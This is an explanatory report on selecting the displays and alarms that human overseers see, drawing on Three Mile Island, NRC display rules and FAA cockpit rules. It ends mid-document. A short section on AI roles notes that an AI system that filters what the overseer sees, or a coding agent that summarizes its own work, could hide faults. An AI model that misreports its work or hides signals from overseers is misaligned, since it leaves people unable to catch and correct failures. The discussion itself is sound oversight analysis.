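# Choosing which monitored signals a human overseer must see in safety-critical systems

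## What the instruments measure and what the overseer sees

Power plants, aircraft, hospital monitors and chemical works all measure far more than one person can watch, so someone has to decide which measurements reach the overseer, in what form and when. The overseer is the person responsible for noticing that a system is going wrong and stepping in. A monitored signal is any quantity or status that the system measures or records, whether or not a person ever sees it. A monitored signal that stands for something physical or operational, such as a voltage that represents coolant pressure, is also a parameter. A displayed signal is one that designers show the overseer, either permanently or under stated conditions.

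Nuclear power has the fullest public record of how people make this choice, in large part because of one accident.

### The control room at Three Mile Island

At 4:00 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. In this type of reactor, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to the steam generators. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds both water and steam, keeps the pressure high enough for the water to stay liquid. With the steam generators no longer removing the heat, the pressure rose, a relief valve on the pressurizer opened, and the reactor shut itself down within about ten seconds. The plant had behaved as designed up to this point, but when the pressure dropped, the relief valve stuck open instead of closing. Coolant escaped through it for more than two hours.

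The control board had an indicator for this valve. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Investigation into Information Flow During the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) traces the error to the indicator's wiring. The indicator took its state from the electrical coil that operated the valve, so the board showed "closed" when the coil lost power, whether or not the valve had closed. The crew thought the indicator showed the valve's position, but it showed only the command sent to the valve.

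No instrument at Three Mile Island Unit 2 measured the water level in the reactor vessel. The crew relied on the level in the pressurizer, which in normal running indicates fairly well how much water is in the whole system. With a valve open at the top of the pressurizer, it no longer did. The pressurizer level began to climb within a minute of the reactor shutdown, set off a high-level alarm at three and a half minutes and went off the top of the scale two minutes later, all while the system was losing water. Operators had learned to expect the level to fall in a loss of coolant. *TMI-2* (Rempe and Knudson, 2013), a review of the plant's instruments for Idaho National Laboratory, recounts that they concluded the system was nearly full and cut back the emergency cooling water. The top of the core began to come out of the water between 114 and 120 minutes. The accident damaged every fuel assembly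 and melted nearly half of the core material.

Evidence of the leak reached the control room all morning. It arrived one component at a time, though, and each piece had a local explanation. Pieced together from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Rempe and Knudson, the main indications and the crew's readings of them were these:

| Indication | How the staff read it or responded | What was happening |
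|---|---|---|
| Relief valve shown as closed | The valve is shut | The coil had no power; the valve was open |
| Pressurizer level off the top of the scale | Too much water; cut back emergency cooling | Expanding coolant was filling the pressurizer while the total fell |
| Coolant pumps vibrating, flow falling | The pumps are at risk; stop them | Steam was replacing water in the pipes |
| Pressure rising in the reactor building | Steam generator B may be leaking; isolate it | Coolant was escaping through the relief valve and a burst drain tank |
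| Neutron count rising | The chain reaction may be restarting; add boron | With less water around the core, more neutrons reached the detectors |
| Coolant outlet temperature off the scale | The sensor may be out of calibration in steam | The fuel was heating steam well past boiling point |

Most of these responses made sense for the component involved. Stopping a vibrating pump, for example, protected the pump, but it also ended the last forced flow of coolant through the core.

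The outlet temperature row is the most informative, because two readings were enough to reach the right conclusion. About half an hour after the last pumps stopped, the gauge for one of the two coolant loops passed its maximum of 620 °F (327 °C). At that temperature, water stays liquid only if the pressure is at least 1,787 pounds per square inch, and the pressure was about 700 and falling. The pipe therefore held superheated steam, and only fuel no longer covered by water could have heated steam that far. Both readings were available in the control room, but no display combined them, and the staff first spent time checking whether the thermometer was reliable.

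The 52 thermocouples (electrical thermometers) mounted just above the fuel provided more direct evidence. The plant computer could print their readings only up to 700 °F (371 °C). Above that it printed a question mark, as it did for a faulty sensor. Between 8 and 9 a.m., technicians used test equipment at the cabling to take readings by hand, which ranged from 80 °F to 2,620 °F. Five of these readings reached the station manager, some above 2,000 °F and some below 100 °F, with a warning that the sensors might be damaged. He concluded that the core was hot and saw no further use for the readings. Some of the technicians had concluded that the core might be uncovered, but their supervisor did not pass that on. The complete set of readings, finished after he had left, did not reach the senior staff that day.

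Bad displays do not explain all of this. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's investigators doubted that people with this training could fairly have been expected to infer the extent of the core damage, but thought the obvious superheat should have prompted the staff to recheck the other readings. The station manager knew that the outlet temperature was above 700 °F and that there was steam in the system, but by his own account he did not connect either fact with an uncovered core. A better display would have left the staff with fewer inferences to make, but nobody can say whether it would have been enough, given their training and their mistaken belief that the system was too full of water.

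### Safety functions and human control

A safety function is something that must keep happening for the system to stay safe. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Human Factors Review Guidelines for the Safety Parameter Display System (SPDS)* (1984), written for the concise display that American plants had to add after the accident, list five for a reactor:

- control of the nuclear reaction
- cooling of the core and removal of its heat
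- integrity of the coolant system
- control of radioactivity
- the condition of the containment building

By comparison, the 1979 control room had indications for valves, pumps, tanks and pipes, but none that directly showed whether water was still covering and cooling the core. The crew had to infer this from separate readings while under stress.

Under the same guidelines, the display should help an operator comprehend the state of the plant in stressful conditions, determine quickly and reliably whether it is safe, and intervene when a person is needed. Human control, in this sense, is the overseer's ability to notice a problem, understand it and change the outcome in time, which takes more than the authority to act. The crew at Three Mile Island had the authority and the equipment, since a second valve in the same line could stop the leak and the emergency pumps could refill the vessel.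 They had also noticed a lot of trouble, but they did not understand it. They closed the second valve 2 hours and 19 minutes into the accident, about twenty minutes after the core had begun to uncover, and even then they did not realize how much water had been lost.

### Four levels of visibility

A monitored signal can be recorded only, available on request, always displayed, or alarmed. Unit 2 had equipment at all four levels, so "displayed or not displayed" is too coarse a distinction to describe what happened that morning.

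At the lowest level, a device called the reactimeter wrote 24 channels to magnetic tape every three seconds, including the pressure in the drain tank that caught the relief valve's discharge. Some of these quantities also appeared on control-room charts, but the detailed record was only on the tape. The record was excellent, and investigators later relied heavily on it, but it did little to help the people in charge on the day. The site representative of the reactor's manufacturer could not recall learning that the valve had stuck open until March 29, when staff read out the data.

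The plant computer monitored roughly 3,000 parameters and could print the value of any of them on request, but an operator had to leave the control panels and wait several seconds for the printout. At 6:18 a.m. an operator requested the temperatures in the outlet pipes of the relief valve and the two safety valves, which were 229, 190 and 194 °F respectively. The crew took the higher temperature as a sign of a leaking valve, closed the second valve in that line, and saw the pressure in the reactor building fall. A signal available on request can therefore help, but only if the operator already suspects a problem and knows which value would test that suspicion.

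Gauges and paper strip charts were always visible, so operators could see trends without having to request them. They were also the only continuous record of some important quantities, including coolant pressure across its full range. But they were not easy to read. Rempe and Knudson describe charts that typically moved at an inch an hour, recorders that printed several parameters on top of one another, and paper jams that went uncorrected for hours.

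An alarm does more than a permanent display because it calls the overseer's attention to a change, but a signal with an alarm may still not reach the overseer in practice. Unit 2's alarm printer took 4.2 seconds per alarm and could hold 1,365 alarms in its queue, which is more than an hour and a half of printing. At one point it was at least 161 minutes behind. At 167 minutes the operators cleared the queue to get current information. This destroyed the alarm records from minute 74 onward, the period in which the core first uncovered and heated up.

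When engineers remove a signal from a display, they usually leave the sensor connected. It may still feed the recorder, the computer and the automatic protection, which at Three Mile Island shut the reactor down on high pressure without human action. But the overseer has to do more to get the information. If a signal that used to trigger an alarm is only displayed, the overseer has to look at it unprompted. If it is available only on request, the overseer has to think of asking for it. If it is only recorded, it can help investigators but is hardly any use to the person who might have prevented the accident. It is therefore hard to judge a proposal to drop a signal unless it specifies whether the signal will still be displayed, available on request or only recorded.

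Signals can also become hidden from the overseer without anyone proposing to hide them. Rempe and Knudson found that missing data often resulted from preset limits, which designers had matched to the expected operating range rather than to what the sensor could measure. The thermocouples above the core could measure up to about 1,100 °C, but the computer did not report readings above 371 °C. The reactimeter's pressure channel covered only the upper part of the range, and the pressure was below that for most of the accident. In both cases the overseer lost the signal because the plant had left normal conditions, which is when the overseer most needed it.

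### Hidden faults and buried ones

Leaving a signal off the display hides any fault that only that signal would reveal, but showing too many signals can keep the overseer from noticing the one that matters. That crew should arguably have been shown more of the thermocouple readings and far fewer of the printed alarms. Rempe and Knudson similarly write that superfluous and sometimes conflicting data may overwhelm operators who have to make urgent decisions.

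After the accident, a panel of specialists reviewed the roughly 3,000 measurements and identified 300 of interest, which suggests that about nine-tenths of what the plant measured did little to help explain what had gone wrong. The panel also drew up a prioritized list of 170 measurements. The specialists had hindsight and were choosing inputs for computer simulations of the accident, so their list doesn't show what an operator needed to see at 5 a.m.

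The useful tenth of the signals is hard to identify beforehand. In normal running, the temperature along a core thermocouple varies by only 25 to 35 °C, so a designer trying to reduce clutter could reasonably have made it one of the first signals to remove. How often operators consult a signal in normal running is weak evidence of its value in an emergency. Choosing among existing signals also doesn't help when the necessary sensor is missing. Rearranging the control board could not have shown the relief valve's true position, because nothing measured it. The regulator later required plants to install a positive indication of the valve's position.

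### Three roles for AI

Artificial intelligence can enter this arrangement in three places, and each raises a different question about displays.

When an AI system runs the process, for instance by adjusting pumps and valves, the overseer watches both the plant and the controller, and the plant's sensors remain an independent check. Good automatic control can make some of those sensors less informative. If a tank leaks and the controller keeps refilling it, the level stays steady and no longer reveals the leak, so the overseer also needs to see the inflow.

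An AI system can choose what the overseer is shown without acting on the process itself, by ranking alarms, picking the screen or summarizing many signals in a sentence. This changes how visible each signal is, perhaps from minute to minute. When the system wrongly makes a signal less visible, the overseer sees the same uneventful screen they would see if the plant were healthy.

An AI system can also be the thing overseen. For a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software with little step-by-step direction, the monitored signals are the commands it runs, the files it changes, the results of its tests and the text it produces along the way. The agent writes some of these signals itself. Like the valve indicator of 1979, an agent's statement that it has fixed a fault is not a measurement of the outcome.

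The system being overseen can also be the one that chooses what the overseer sees, as when a coding agent summarizes its own work for its supervisor.

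## How nuclear regulators set the minimum display

After the accident, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required a safety parameter display system (SPDS), a concise display that gathers the most important parameters in one place, alongside the existing control boards. The NRC settled the requirements in December 1982 in Supplement 1 to NUREG-0737. It specified what information the display had to provide, let each plant choose the signals, and required the plant to justify in writing that its choice was sufficient.

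A separate document, Regulatory Guide 1.97, covers the instruments that must keep working during an accident. For many years it included a list of signals, but the NRC later replaced the list with criteria for choosing signals, which brought the guide closer to the SPDS approach.

### From five functions to a set of parameters

The NRC's *Safety Parameter Display System (SPDS)* (1984), a chapter of the manual that its staff use to review plants, sets out the procedure:

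1. The NRC fixes the five safety functions, from control of the nuclear reaction to the condition of the containment building. The display has to give operators at least enough information about each.
2. The plant chooses the parameters, using engineering judgment about its own design.
3. The plant writes a safety analysis. This explains why the chosen parameters are sufficient to assess each function across a wide range of events, including events with symptoms of a severe accident.
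4. The plant works out whether it needs permission. If the display raises a safety question that the NRC has not reviewed, or changes the operating limits in the plant's license, NRC review comes first. Otherwise the plant can install the display and send in the analysis once its own safety committee has gone through it, or it can ask for an early review.
5. NRC staff check the analysis and, if they choose, audit the display on site. The NRC can halt the project over a serious safety question or a seriously inadequate analysis.

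If a plant asked for an early review, NRC staff had to conclude that the variables were sufficient for the five functions. If a plant went ahead on its own, staff at first had only to find the variables "generally adequate", and could audit the finished system later. The NRC accepted this looser check because it did not want its reviews to delay an improvement it thought plants could make quickly. Supplement 1 wasn't binding by itself. Lapinsky, Eckenrode and colleagues (1989), in *A Status Report Regarding Industry Implementation of Safety Parameter Display Systems*, explain that the NRC imposed it through orders and license conditions for individual plants, so that each could negotiate a schedule it could meet.

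In its written analysis, a plant has to show, for each function, that the chosen parameters would reveal trouble, including in accidents the plant has never had. It can't justify a short list of signals by pointing out which gauges its operators look at most. NRC staff also compare the parameters with the plant's emergency procedures, because a display that leaves out what the procedures tell operators to check is not much use in an emergency.

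Besides showing the right parameters, the display has to be concise, convenient to the operators, and continuous. Lapinsky and colleagues do not count a display as continuous if operators have to call up the information, even if they can do so at any time. They accepted a single dedicated screen, or a set of screen pages if something always in view alerted the operator when a safety function changed state. One status light per function is not enough. The NRC also wants the variables behind each light to be available, along with trends for the key ones. It compares the whole display to the basic attitude and flight instruments that show a pilot what an airplane is doing.

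A display can also mislead by showing old values. If the screen refreshes every few seconds but the computer samples the sensor only once a minute, a changing value will look steady. Lapinsky and colleagues found systems in which someone could change the sampling rate without the operators knowing, and the operators generally assumed that every value was as recent as the last screen refresh.

NRC staff could also reject a display for showing so much that operators had trouble finding or understanding what they needed. The NRC defined the minimum by safety function but described this upper limit only by its effect on the user. A designer can therefore check fairly directly whether a parameter is missing, but has to test the display with operators to find out whether it shows too many.

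### Why core cooling takes several readings

In a pressurized-water reactor, the type at Three Mile Island, no single measurement directly shows whether the core is getting enough cooling. Operators have to infer it from several readings at once. The parameters that Lapinsky and colleagues regard as acceptable for this function each contribute something different:

| Parameter | What it adds |
|---|---|
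| Subcooling margin | How far the coolant is below its boiling point at the current pressure |
| Coolant level | How much water remains to carry heat away |
| Core exit temperature | Whether the water leaving the fuel is overheating, an early sign of inadequate cooling |
| Hot-leg and cold-leg temperatures (the pipes leaving and entering the reactor vessel) | Whether water is still circulating by natural convection when the pumps are off |
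| Steam generator level | Whether the steam generators have water to take up the heat |
| Steam generator pressure | Whether the steam side of the plant is intact and able to remove heat |
| Residual heat removal flow | Whether the backup cooling circuit is working when the steam generators are not doing the job |

Heat has to pass from the fuel to the water, from the water to the steam generators, and from there out of the plant. Any of these steps can fail while the readings for the others still look acceptable. For instance, the vessel may be full of water when there is no way to remove the water's heat, or the steam generators may be able to take up heat when none reaches them because circulation has stopped.

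The subcooling margin, calculated from temperature and pressure, is the closest thing to a direct reading. Nobody displayed it in 1979. At the pressure the plant had fallen to by then, water boils at roughly 503 °F, so a subcooling display would have shown the crew that the coolant was more than 110 °F above its boiling point. The margin is most useful while the water is still liquid, when it confirms that cooling is working and shows roughly how far the water is from boiling. Once the water boils, the operator also needs to know how much of it remains, which the level reading shows and the margin does not.

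Some of the parameters overlap on purpose. Core exit temperature is used to calculate subcooling and helps operators judge natural circulation, but under certain conditions it may not show that circulation when the hot-leg and cold-leg temperatures would. Lapinsky and colleagues thought average coolant temperature and feedwater flow were less useful, because the parameters in the table give the same information more directly or for more kinds of accident.

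A boiling-water reactor, in which the water turns to steam inside the reactor vessel, needs far fewer signals for the same function. The main indicator is the water level in the vessel. General Electric, the manufacturer, found in its analyses that fuel damage is unlikely as long as water covers two-thirds of the core, and operators follow emergency procedures that specify what to do at various levels. The sample list for core cooling in these reactors has only two entries: the water level in the vessel and the temperature in the drywell, which is the part of the containment around the vessel. The number of signals an overseer needs for a safety function therefore depends on the machine, so it would be a mistake to copy a count from one design to another.

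Across all five functions, the sample list for pressurized-water reactors has 19 different entries and the one for boiling-water reactors has 14, compared with the thousands of parameters on the Three Mile Island computer. These lists are examples of acceptable minimums, and the real systems included many additional variables. Some entries cover several instruments, such as "all effluent stack monitors". A few entries serve more than one function. Steam generator pressure, for example, helps to show both that heat is leaving the core and that the coolant system is intact. Pressurizer level, the reading that misled the crew in 1979, is not on the pressurized-water list.

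To get displays installed quickly, NRC staff did not require information that would have meant adding new sensors. Partly for this reason, Lapinsky and colleagues excluded continuous monitoring of radioactivity in the coolant from the display review. The existing monitors shut off when the containment sealed, and a replacement would have been a new design requirement. The minimum display was thus the best selection from the instruments a plant already had. The NRC handled missing sensors separately. Its *Control Room Design*, which summarizes the post-accident program, records that another item required the industry to develop and install level detection for pressurized-water reactors, the measurement the crew at Three Mile Island had lacked.

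### Which instruments have to survive an accident

Regulatory Guide 1.97 deals with what a plant must be able to measure during an accident, over what range, and how tough the instrument has to be. Its second revision, the NRC's *Instrumentation for Light-Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants to Assess Plant and Environs Conditions* (1980), sorts variables into five types by what operators use them for:

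| Type | What the variable is for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Taking a planned manual action that a safety function depends on and that nothing performs automatically | Depends on the plant |
| B | Telling whether a safety function is being performed | Water level in a boiling-water reactor |
| C | Telling whether a barrier to radioactive release could fail or has failed | Hydrogen concentration in the containment |
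| D | Telling whether an individual safety system is operating | Relief valve position |
| E | Estimating how much radioactivity is escaping | Radioactivity along the planned release paths |

The barriers in Type C are the metal cladding around the fuel, the boundary of the coolant system, and the containment. A variable can belong to several types. For example, the table for boiling-water reactors lists coolant pressure as both Type B and Type C, so its instrument has to meet the stricter set of requirements.

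The NRC gave no list of Type A variables, because they depend on which actions the designer leaves to people. A designer can therefore take a variable out of Type A by automating the action, though the operator may still need it under Type B to see whether the automation has worked. The Type A definition covers only planned actions in the accidents that the plant's design takes into account. It excludes contingency actions, even those in the written procedures.

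A second classification sets the quality required of each instrument. Category 1, the strictest, requires instruments to withstand accident conditions, run on standby power, and still give operators the information they need if any one component fails. Category 2 is less strict and generally covers instruments that show the operating status of systems. Category 3, for backup and diagnosis, requires high-quality commercial equipment.

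A variable's category depends on its type and on whether it is a key variable. A key variable is the single variable, or one of the smallest group, that most directly shows whether a safety function is being performed or, for Type D, whether a safety system is operating and, for Type E, how much radioactive material is escaping. Type A variables and the key variables of Types B and C belong in Category 1, and the key variables of Types D and E generally belong in Category 2. In a boiling-water reactor, the water level in the vessel is in Category 1, while the position of the control rods, which operators use to verify a shutdown, is in Category 3. If several variables are needed to show that a function is working, as with core cooling in a pressurized-water reactor, they are all key variables and need high-quality instruments.

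A variable's category in the guide determines whether an operator has to ask for its reading, as well as whether its sensor will survive the accident. The plant must display Category 1 readings continuously, although it can use a recorder to do so. It can store Category 2 and 3 readings and show them on demand, unless operators need to see the immediate trend.

Several provisions are plainly a response to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Instruments should stay on scale throughout an accident. The guide notes that designers had sometimes matched ranges to the points at which alarms or automatic protection would act. The range for core thermocouples in a boiling-water reactor runs to 2,300 °F, whereas the computer at Three Mile Island stopped printing values at 700 °F. Containment pressure gauges should read to three times the design pressure for a concrete building and four times for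 a steel one. Sensors should measure the variable itself wherever practicable, and designers can use an indirect measurement only if analysis shows that it will be unambiguous, a requirement the old relief valve indicator would not have met.

### From a list to selection criteria

For Types B to E, the 1980 guide prescribed a minimum list of variables, with tables for each of the two reactor designs giving each variable's range, category and purpose. An inspector can check a plant against the list item by item, and an operator must ask for an exception to leave one out. But the list also fixes in advance which variables matter, and its tables were designed for water-cooled reactors and the accidents people had in mind in 1980.

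A working group of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which writes technical standards for this equipment, decided to give criteria for selecting variables instead of a list. It also wanted to replace the system of up to three categories within each type with one set of requirements per type, based on the type's importance. The result was IEEE Standard 497-2002, on which the NRC based Revision 4 of its guide. The NRC's *Criteria for Accident Monitoring Instrumentation for Nuclear Power Plants* (2017), the notice of a draft successor, dates that revision to June 2006.

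The 2016 edition of the standard extended the criteria beyond the events that a plant's design allows for to include severe accidents, according to its abstract (IEEE, 2016). This edition adds a sixth group, Type F, for parameters that staff may need when following severe accident management guidelines, the instructions for accidents that have gone beyond the ordinary emergency procedures. The NRC endorsed the edition, with exceptions and clarifications, in Revision 5 of its guide. The NRC's announcement of that revision, *Criteria for Accident Monitoring Instrumentation for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), describes the new approach as more technology-neutral and closer to international standards.

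Revision 5 is voluntary. A licensed plant can keep using guidance the NRC accepted earlier, as long as its licensing basis stays the same. Control rooms that follow the 1980 tables can therefore operate alongside new designs based on criteria.

Moving from a list to criteria makes the selection fit the plant better, but makes the reasoning harder to check. A missing variable is obvious in a list, but to check a selection based on criteria, a reviewer has to follow the designer's argument and notice any accident the designer forgot, which takes more expertise and time. The standard partly addresses this with separate provisions for documenting how the designer selected the variables, how well the instruments must perform, and how the control room will display them.

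### What reviewers found at 57 reactors

The SPDS had used the same division of labor since 1982, so its record gives some idea of how well plants choose when the regulator leaves the choice to them. By the time of their report, Lapinsky and colleagues, all NRC staff, had the results for 57 reactor units:

| Requirement | Units that met it, out of 57 |
|---|---|
| Designed to operate in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions | 57 |
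| Convenient location | 40 |
| Concise display | 37 |
| Enough parameters for the five safety functions | 25 |
| Continuous display | 21 |
| Procedures and training for use with and without the display | 21 |
| Human factors principles | 12 |
| Reliability | 12 |

Fewer than half of the units had a sufficient set of parameters. Lapinsky and colleagues found the selection of parameters inadequate at 29 units, most often because the plant had left out variables for heat removal, radioactivity or the containment. Typical omissions were the status of the valves that seal the containment, the hydrogen concentration inside it, radiation readings, and the flow in the residual heat removal system.

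The counts need some care. The 25 sufficient and 29 inadequate units add up to 54, and Lapinsky and colleagues do not account for the other three. They also rejected 17 designs under a separate requirement, which concerns how the plant selected its information. Most of those 17 left out too much, and a few showed too much. For details of the omissions they refer back to the findings on minimum parameters, so the 17 designs and the 29 units must largely overlap, and adding them together would count many of the same displays twice. They don't say why one number is so much smaller than the other. One possible reason is that reactors at the same site can share a design. (By coincidence, 17 units also failed the requirement for a convenient location, including one whose screen hung from the ceiling, too far up for anyone to read.)

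Omission was clearly the more common fault in these displays, but that is weak evidence about which fault is more dangerous. Reviewers could easily find a missing parameter because they had a defined minimum to check against, but they had no equivalent maximum. The displays they rejected for overload either crowded so many variables onto the main screen that it was hard to read, or spread them over so many poorly organized pages that operators got lost.

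The worst results had little to do with which parameters the plant had chosen. Twice as many units had a sufficient set of parameters as had a reliable display. Nine systems showed inaccurate or incorrect information. Some had a leak alarm that was always on, because the programmers had compared the water entering the coolant system with the water leaving it and forgotten to account for normal losses and the flow to the pump seals. At one plant, a main user of the display thought a certain color meant that there was too little valid data to judge a safety function, when it actually meant that the function was in jeopardy. At several plants, managers had told operators not to use the display.

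More than five years after the NRC called for prompt installation, its staff estimated that about three-quarters of American plants still had no fully operational SPDS. The agency sent the report to every plant with a letter in 1989 but imposed no new requirements. Supplement 1 still set out what the NRC expected.

### A supplement to the full instruments

The SPDS could be small because Supplement 1 treats it as an addition to the control room's basic instruments, which by themselves must give operators the information they need for safe operation. The NRC therefore did not require the SPDS to withstand earthquakes or to keep working after any single failure, as it does for the most important instruments. It did require electrical isolation, so that a fault in the display could not spread to the safety systems.

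The NRC also worried that operators would rely too heavily on a convenient display. It therefore required plants to write procedures for judging the safety of the reactor with and without the SPDS, and to train operators to handle accidents both ways. Lapinsky and colleagues state that operators should not act on the SPDS alone, even when it shows a calculated value that is not available anywhere else in the control room.

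This is in some tension with another of their rules. They rejected any SPDS that made users leave it to find out whether a safety function was in trouble. The two rules are compatible if the display is for assessment and the control boards are for confirmation. An operator should be able to tell from the SPDS alone that core cooling is failing, and should then check the other instruments before acting.

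The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that a safety parameter display system (SPDS) showing roughly 19 parameters could be enough for trained people to judge a plant's condition quickly, with all the other instruments within reach. It never found that so few parameters were enough to run a reactor through an accident. The SPDS is often the obvious precedent for cutting a large number of signals down to a few, but removing the other instruments as well would need a separate justification.

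### The rules in late 2026

For existing American plants, the SPDS requirement still comes from Supplement 1 and the orders and license conditions that put it into effect. NRC reviewers also have more recent guidance in the *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, revised in 2020, which includes a section on the SPDS. Guidance in this series does not legally bind plants.

Developers of new reactors can apply under Part 53 of the federal regulations on nuclear energy. The relevant section, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, requires features that show operators a minimum set of parameters defining the safety status of the plant. The same features must be able to show the full range of important parameters and their trends on demand, and to indicate when the plant is approaching or exceeding a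 limit. As of July 2026 the section also required, among other things:

- automatic indication when someone has bypassed a safety system, and of whether the system is operable
- direct indication of equipment status, with the open or closed position of relief and safety valves as an example
- instruments to measure, record and display key parameters, such as temperatures, pressures, radiation levels and possible damage to the fuel

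The section does not repeat the five functions of 1982, which suit a water-cooled reactor with a conventional containment building. The applicant must analyze how the design fulfills its safety functions, then describe which of them depend on people, automation, or physical features that need neither. A developer under Part 53 therefore has more to justify than a plant owner in 1982, who was given a fixed set of functions and only had to choose the parameters.

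The NRC is rewriting much of its rulebook under an executive order of May 2025 that directed a wholesale revision. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reports a 553-page proposal on reactor licensing published that summer. The proposal has no legal force until the agency adopts it, so it does not by itself relieve any plant of its display requirements. In October 2026 the NRC amended Part 53 and the older Part 50 to let applicants reuse evidence from reactors that the Departments of Energy and War had already authorized. That rule leaves the underlying requirements unchanged, according to the agency's statement in FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Another final rule, which followed on November 3, concerns the conduct of licensing hearings, not control rooms. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*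 describes it as a step in the wider revision.

International standards follow a similar pattern. A standards catalog still lists the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard *Functional Design Criteria for a Safety Parameter Display System* (1988) as current. It covers a concise, computer-based display of the main parameters for the critical safety functions of water-cooled reactors. The display can be a separate system or part of the control room's general information system. For accident instruments, IEC's *Criteria for accident monitoring instrumentation for nuclear power generating stations* (2017) adopts the 2016 IEEE standard, including its selection criteria for Types A to F. Users who work within the framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear body, are to read it together with a companion IEC report. The 2017 standard is meant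 for new designs and for modifications to instruments in existing plants.

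## How aviation and medicine set their required displays

American nuclear regulators moved from a list of instruments to criteria for choosing them. For large aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept its list and added a general requirement to inform the crew, so a new design has to satisfy both. Anesthesiologists also work from a list, which their professional society wrote. Researchers have tested one of the listed monitors in a randomized trial of more than 20,000 patients.

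### Two layers of rules for large aircraft

Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations covers airliners and other large aircraft. Section 25.1303 lists the required flight and navigation instruments. Each pilot must have an airspeed indicator, an altimeter, a vertical speed indicator, a bank and pitch indicator, a turn or slip indicator, and a gyroscopic direction indicator. Both pilots must also be able to see a clock, an air thermometer and a magnetic compass. Another section fixes the layout of the four main instruments, with attitude (bank and pitch) at the top center, airspeed to its left, altitude to its right and direction below.

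Section 25.1305 does the same for engines. It has 19 numbered entries for a jet, though some apply only to particular designs. The entries include the fuel quantity in each tank, the oil pressure, oil temperature, gas temperature, fuel flow and rotor speed of each engine, and a fire warning that the crew can see and hear.

The other layer sets requirements without naming instruments. Section 25.1302, which the FAA added in 2013, requires a manufacturer to show that a trained crew can safely perform all the tasks that go with the installed equipment, and to give the crew the information those tasks need. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* requires this information to be unambiguous, precise enough for the task, and accessible to the crew in a way that suits the task's urgency, frequency and duration. The equipment must also behave predictably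 and allow the crew to intervene.

Suppose a procedure for an engine fire tells the crew to confirm that a fuel valve has closed. Neither list of instruments includes the valve's position, but the cockpit has to provide it because the crew needs it for the task. An aircraft with every listed instrument can therefore still fail if it doesn't provide this information.

The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), the notice that introduced the rule, bases it on accident analyses that identified crew performance and error as significant factors in most accidents to large aircraft. An advisory group had also concluded that cockpit design can contribute to such errors. No commenter opposed the proposal, but the manufacturer Cessna called the criteria highly subjective and expected regulators, and even offices within one agency, to disagree about whether a design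 complied. The FAA replied that such differences come from having no criteria at all, and that its guidance and the matching European rule would narrow them. Both points seem right, because the guidance gives assessors a common method but still leaves more room for disagreement about what information is "necessary" than about whether an altimeter is installed.

The duty also applies to fewer cockpits than its wording suggests. Garmin, which makes cockpit electronics, pointed out that most certification projects are changes to existing aircraft, and that these often don't have to meet the latest rules. This matters for aircraft developed from older designs, such as the Boeing 737 MAX.

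### Engine limits that are not emergencies

Engine instruments show how a list of required displays can become outdated. Starting in 2001, a task team of the Aerospace Industries Association (AIA), an American trade body, reviewed the engine rules with members from aircraft and engine manufacturers and from regulators. The team started from an earlier study of engine malfunctions that crews had handled inappropriately. That study documented 79 events between 1959 and 1996, including 34 accidents. In some events, crews had shut down the wrong engine or abandoned a takeoff at too high a speed.

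Part of the trouble, the team argued, was the way a number from an engine test becomes a red mark in the cockpit:

1. The engine manufacturer sets maximum values for quantities such as gas temperature, rotor speed and oil temperature, partly from a 150-hour endurance test.
2. These values go into the engine's official data sheet.
3. The aircraft rules treat every maximum on the data sheet as a limit that the crew must not exceed in normal operation, and they require a red marking for it.
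4. The rules on alerts use red for warnings, which call for immediate action.

Nobody in this sequence has to ask whether exceeding the limit would endanger the aircraft. The manufacturer may have set a temperature limit to lengthen the time between engine overhauls. On some aircraft, hot oil turns the gauge red, but the accompanying message is amber. Boeing trains crews not to respond to excessive gas temperature once the aircraft passes 80 knots on takeoff, but the reading still turns red.

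Two of the incidents that the AIA team collected show what can go wrong when a crew stops a takeoff because of a warning light. In one, the crew saw an amber temperature light at about 80 knots and a red one at 120, and began to stop at about 163. The aircraft ran off the side of the runway and lost its landing gear. In the other, red overtemperature lights came on for both engines and the crew stopped from about 148 knots, bursting a tire. An inspection found nothing wrong with either engine. The first aircraft did have a damaged engine, but large aircraft can take off safely with one engine out. Above a speed that pilots call V1, continuing is safer than stopping.

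The team proposed to match the alert to the consequence:

| What exceeding the limit does | Suggested alert |
|---|---|
| Nothing that needs maintenance, beyond finding the cause | None |
| May have damaged the engine, so mechanics must inspect it after landing | None, advisory or caution |
| May stop the engine, and calls for repair or overhaul | Advisory or caution |
| Creates a hazard unless the crew acts at once | Warning |

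The team thought most limits fall into the first three rows. It also pointed out that crews can't prevent some of the worst failures by watching gauges, because no cockpit reading is directly related to a turbine disk burst and a dangerous overspeed would develop too quickly for anyone to react.

The AIA team wrote that the flight deck should in general still indicate engine limits or show when an engine exceeds them. It objected to marking every certified limit permanently in red and treating each one as a reason for immediate action. It also wanted specialists to test any new color scheme first, because generations of pilots have learned that a red line means a limit.

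The team's own evidence suggests that color may not be the main problem. The team cited a General Electric study of how often crews abandoned a takeoff above V1 after different indications from the company's engines between 1975 and 1996. Crews were three to four times as likely to make this error after a fire warning or an engine-failure light as after a temperature pointer moved into an amber band without setting off a light. But the engine-failure light was amber, and crews made the error at least as often after it as after the red fire light. The team concluded that suppressing alerts during takeoff deserves at least as much attention as changing their color. The comparison between the warnings and the temperature pointer is imperfect, because a fire is more frightening than a warm engine however it is indicated.

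As well as arguing for showing less, the review recommended adding one item to the list, an alert that an engine has failed and dropped below idle. An engine failure can set off separate messages about electrical power, hydraulics and oil pressure, and the crew then has to work out the common cause. A single "engine fail" alert identifies the cause and the engine.

### List or objective

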